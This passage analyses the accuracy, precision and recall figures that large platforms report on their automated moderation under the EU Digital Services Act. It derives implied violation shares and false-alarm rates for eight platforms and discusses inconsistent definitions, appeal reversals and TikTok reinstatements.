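Official reports could supply the rates, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets a common template with separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025, in reports due in early 2026.

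The template covers misses through recall but has no row for the false-alarm rate, which is mentioned only as an example of what a platform may discuss in a text field. The regulation also requires "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on content the system failed to remove.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight social networks. If a platform measured all three indicators on the same items, the share of those items that broke its rules follows from

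share = (1 − accuracy) / (miss rate + recall × (1 − precision)/precision)

and the false-alarm rate follows from that share. The last two columns of this table are arithmetic from the reported figures, and rounding makes them approximate:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Miss rate | Implied share of rule-breaking items | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 48% | at most 1% | below 0.03% |
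| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 27% | at most 2% | below 0.05% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 13% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 7% | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 5% | impossible | – |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 6.2% | 96% | around 60% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1.4% | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 99.85% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |

The platforms clearly didn't measure the same thing. YouTube's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary uploads, of which about 1% broke the rules. TikTok's are consistent with a set of items that were nearly all violations, and in such a set a false-alarm rate of around 60% is almost no guide to the rate for ordinary videos. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe one set of items, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%.

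YouTube's accuracy is 98.9%, the same as a system that removed nothing would score on the implied sample. Facebook reports perfect accuracy but misses almost half of the violations. Both rank ahead of TikTok and Pinterest on accuracy, even though TikTok and Pinterest report far lower miss rates.

TikTok may have calculated its recall as the share of removals that were automatic, which would not count violating videos that nobody found as misses, as recall normally would. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same number as its recall. For the first half of 2026, Social Media Today gives a similar figure, 94.1%, as the share of removals that were automatic. Different definitions may also explain why TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template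 applied, and reported 91.8% for the second half.

The law requires separate figures for each official EU language, which would show whether moderation is worse in some of them. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

Appeals give partial evidence of how often platforms wrongly remove content. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. This reversal rate differs from the false-alarm rate because users are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong, and many never appeal.

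Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed about 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, roughly 0.5% of uploads, and later reinstated 8.4 million of them. The reinstated videos are 4.8% of removals, twice the 2.4% error share implied by the precision in TikTok's EU report, though the two figures cover different regions and periods. The reinstated videos are also about 0.02% of all uploads. Both percentages are correct, but someone worried about wrongful removals could cite the 4.8% while TikTok could cite the 0.02%.

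In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta announces its first worldwide figures for enforcement precision, which show how often its removals are right but not how much it misses. Constantin reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Outsiders could estimate OpenAI's errors only if that report gave the miss rate and false-alarm rate for each kind of action and described the sample of real traffic used to measure them.
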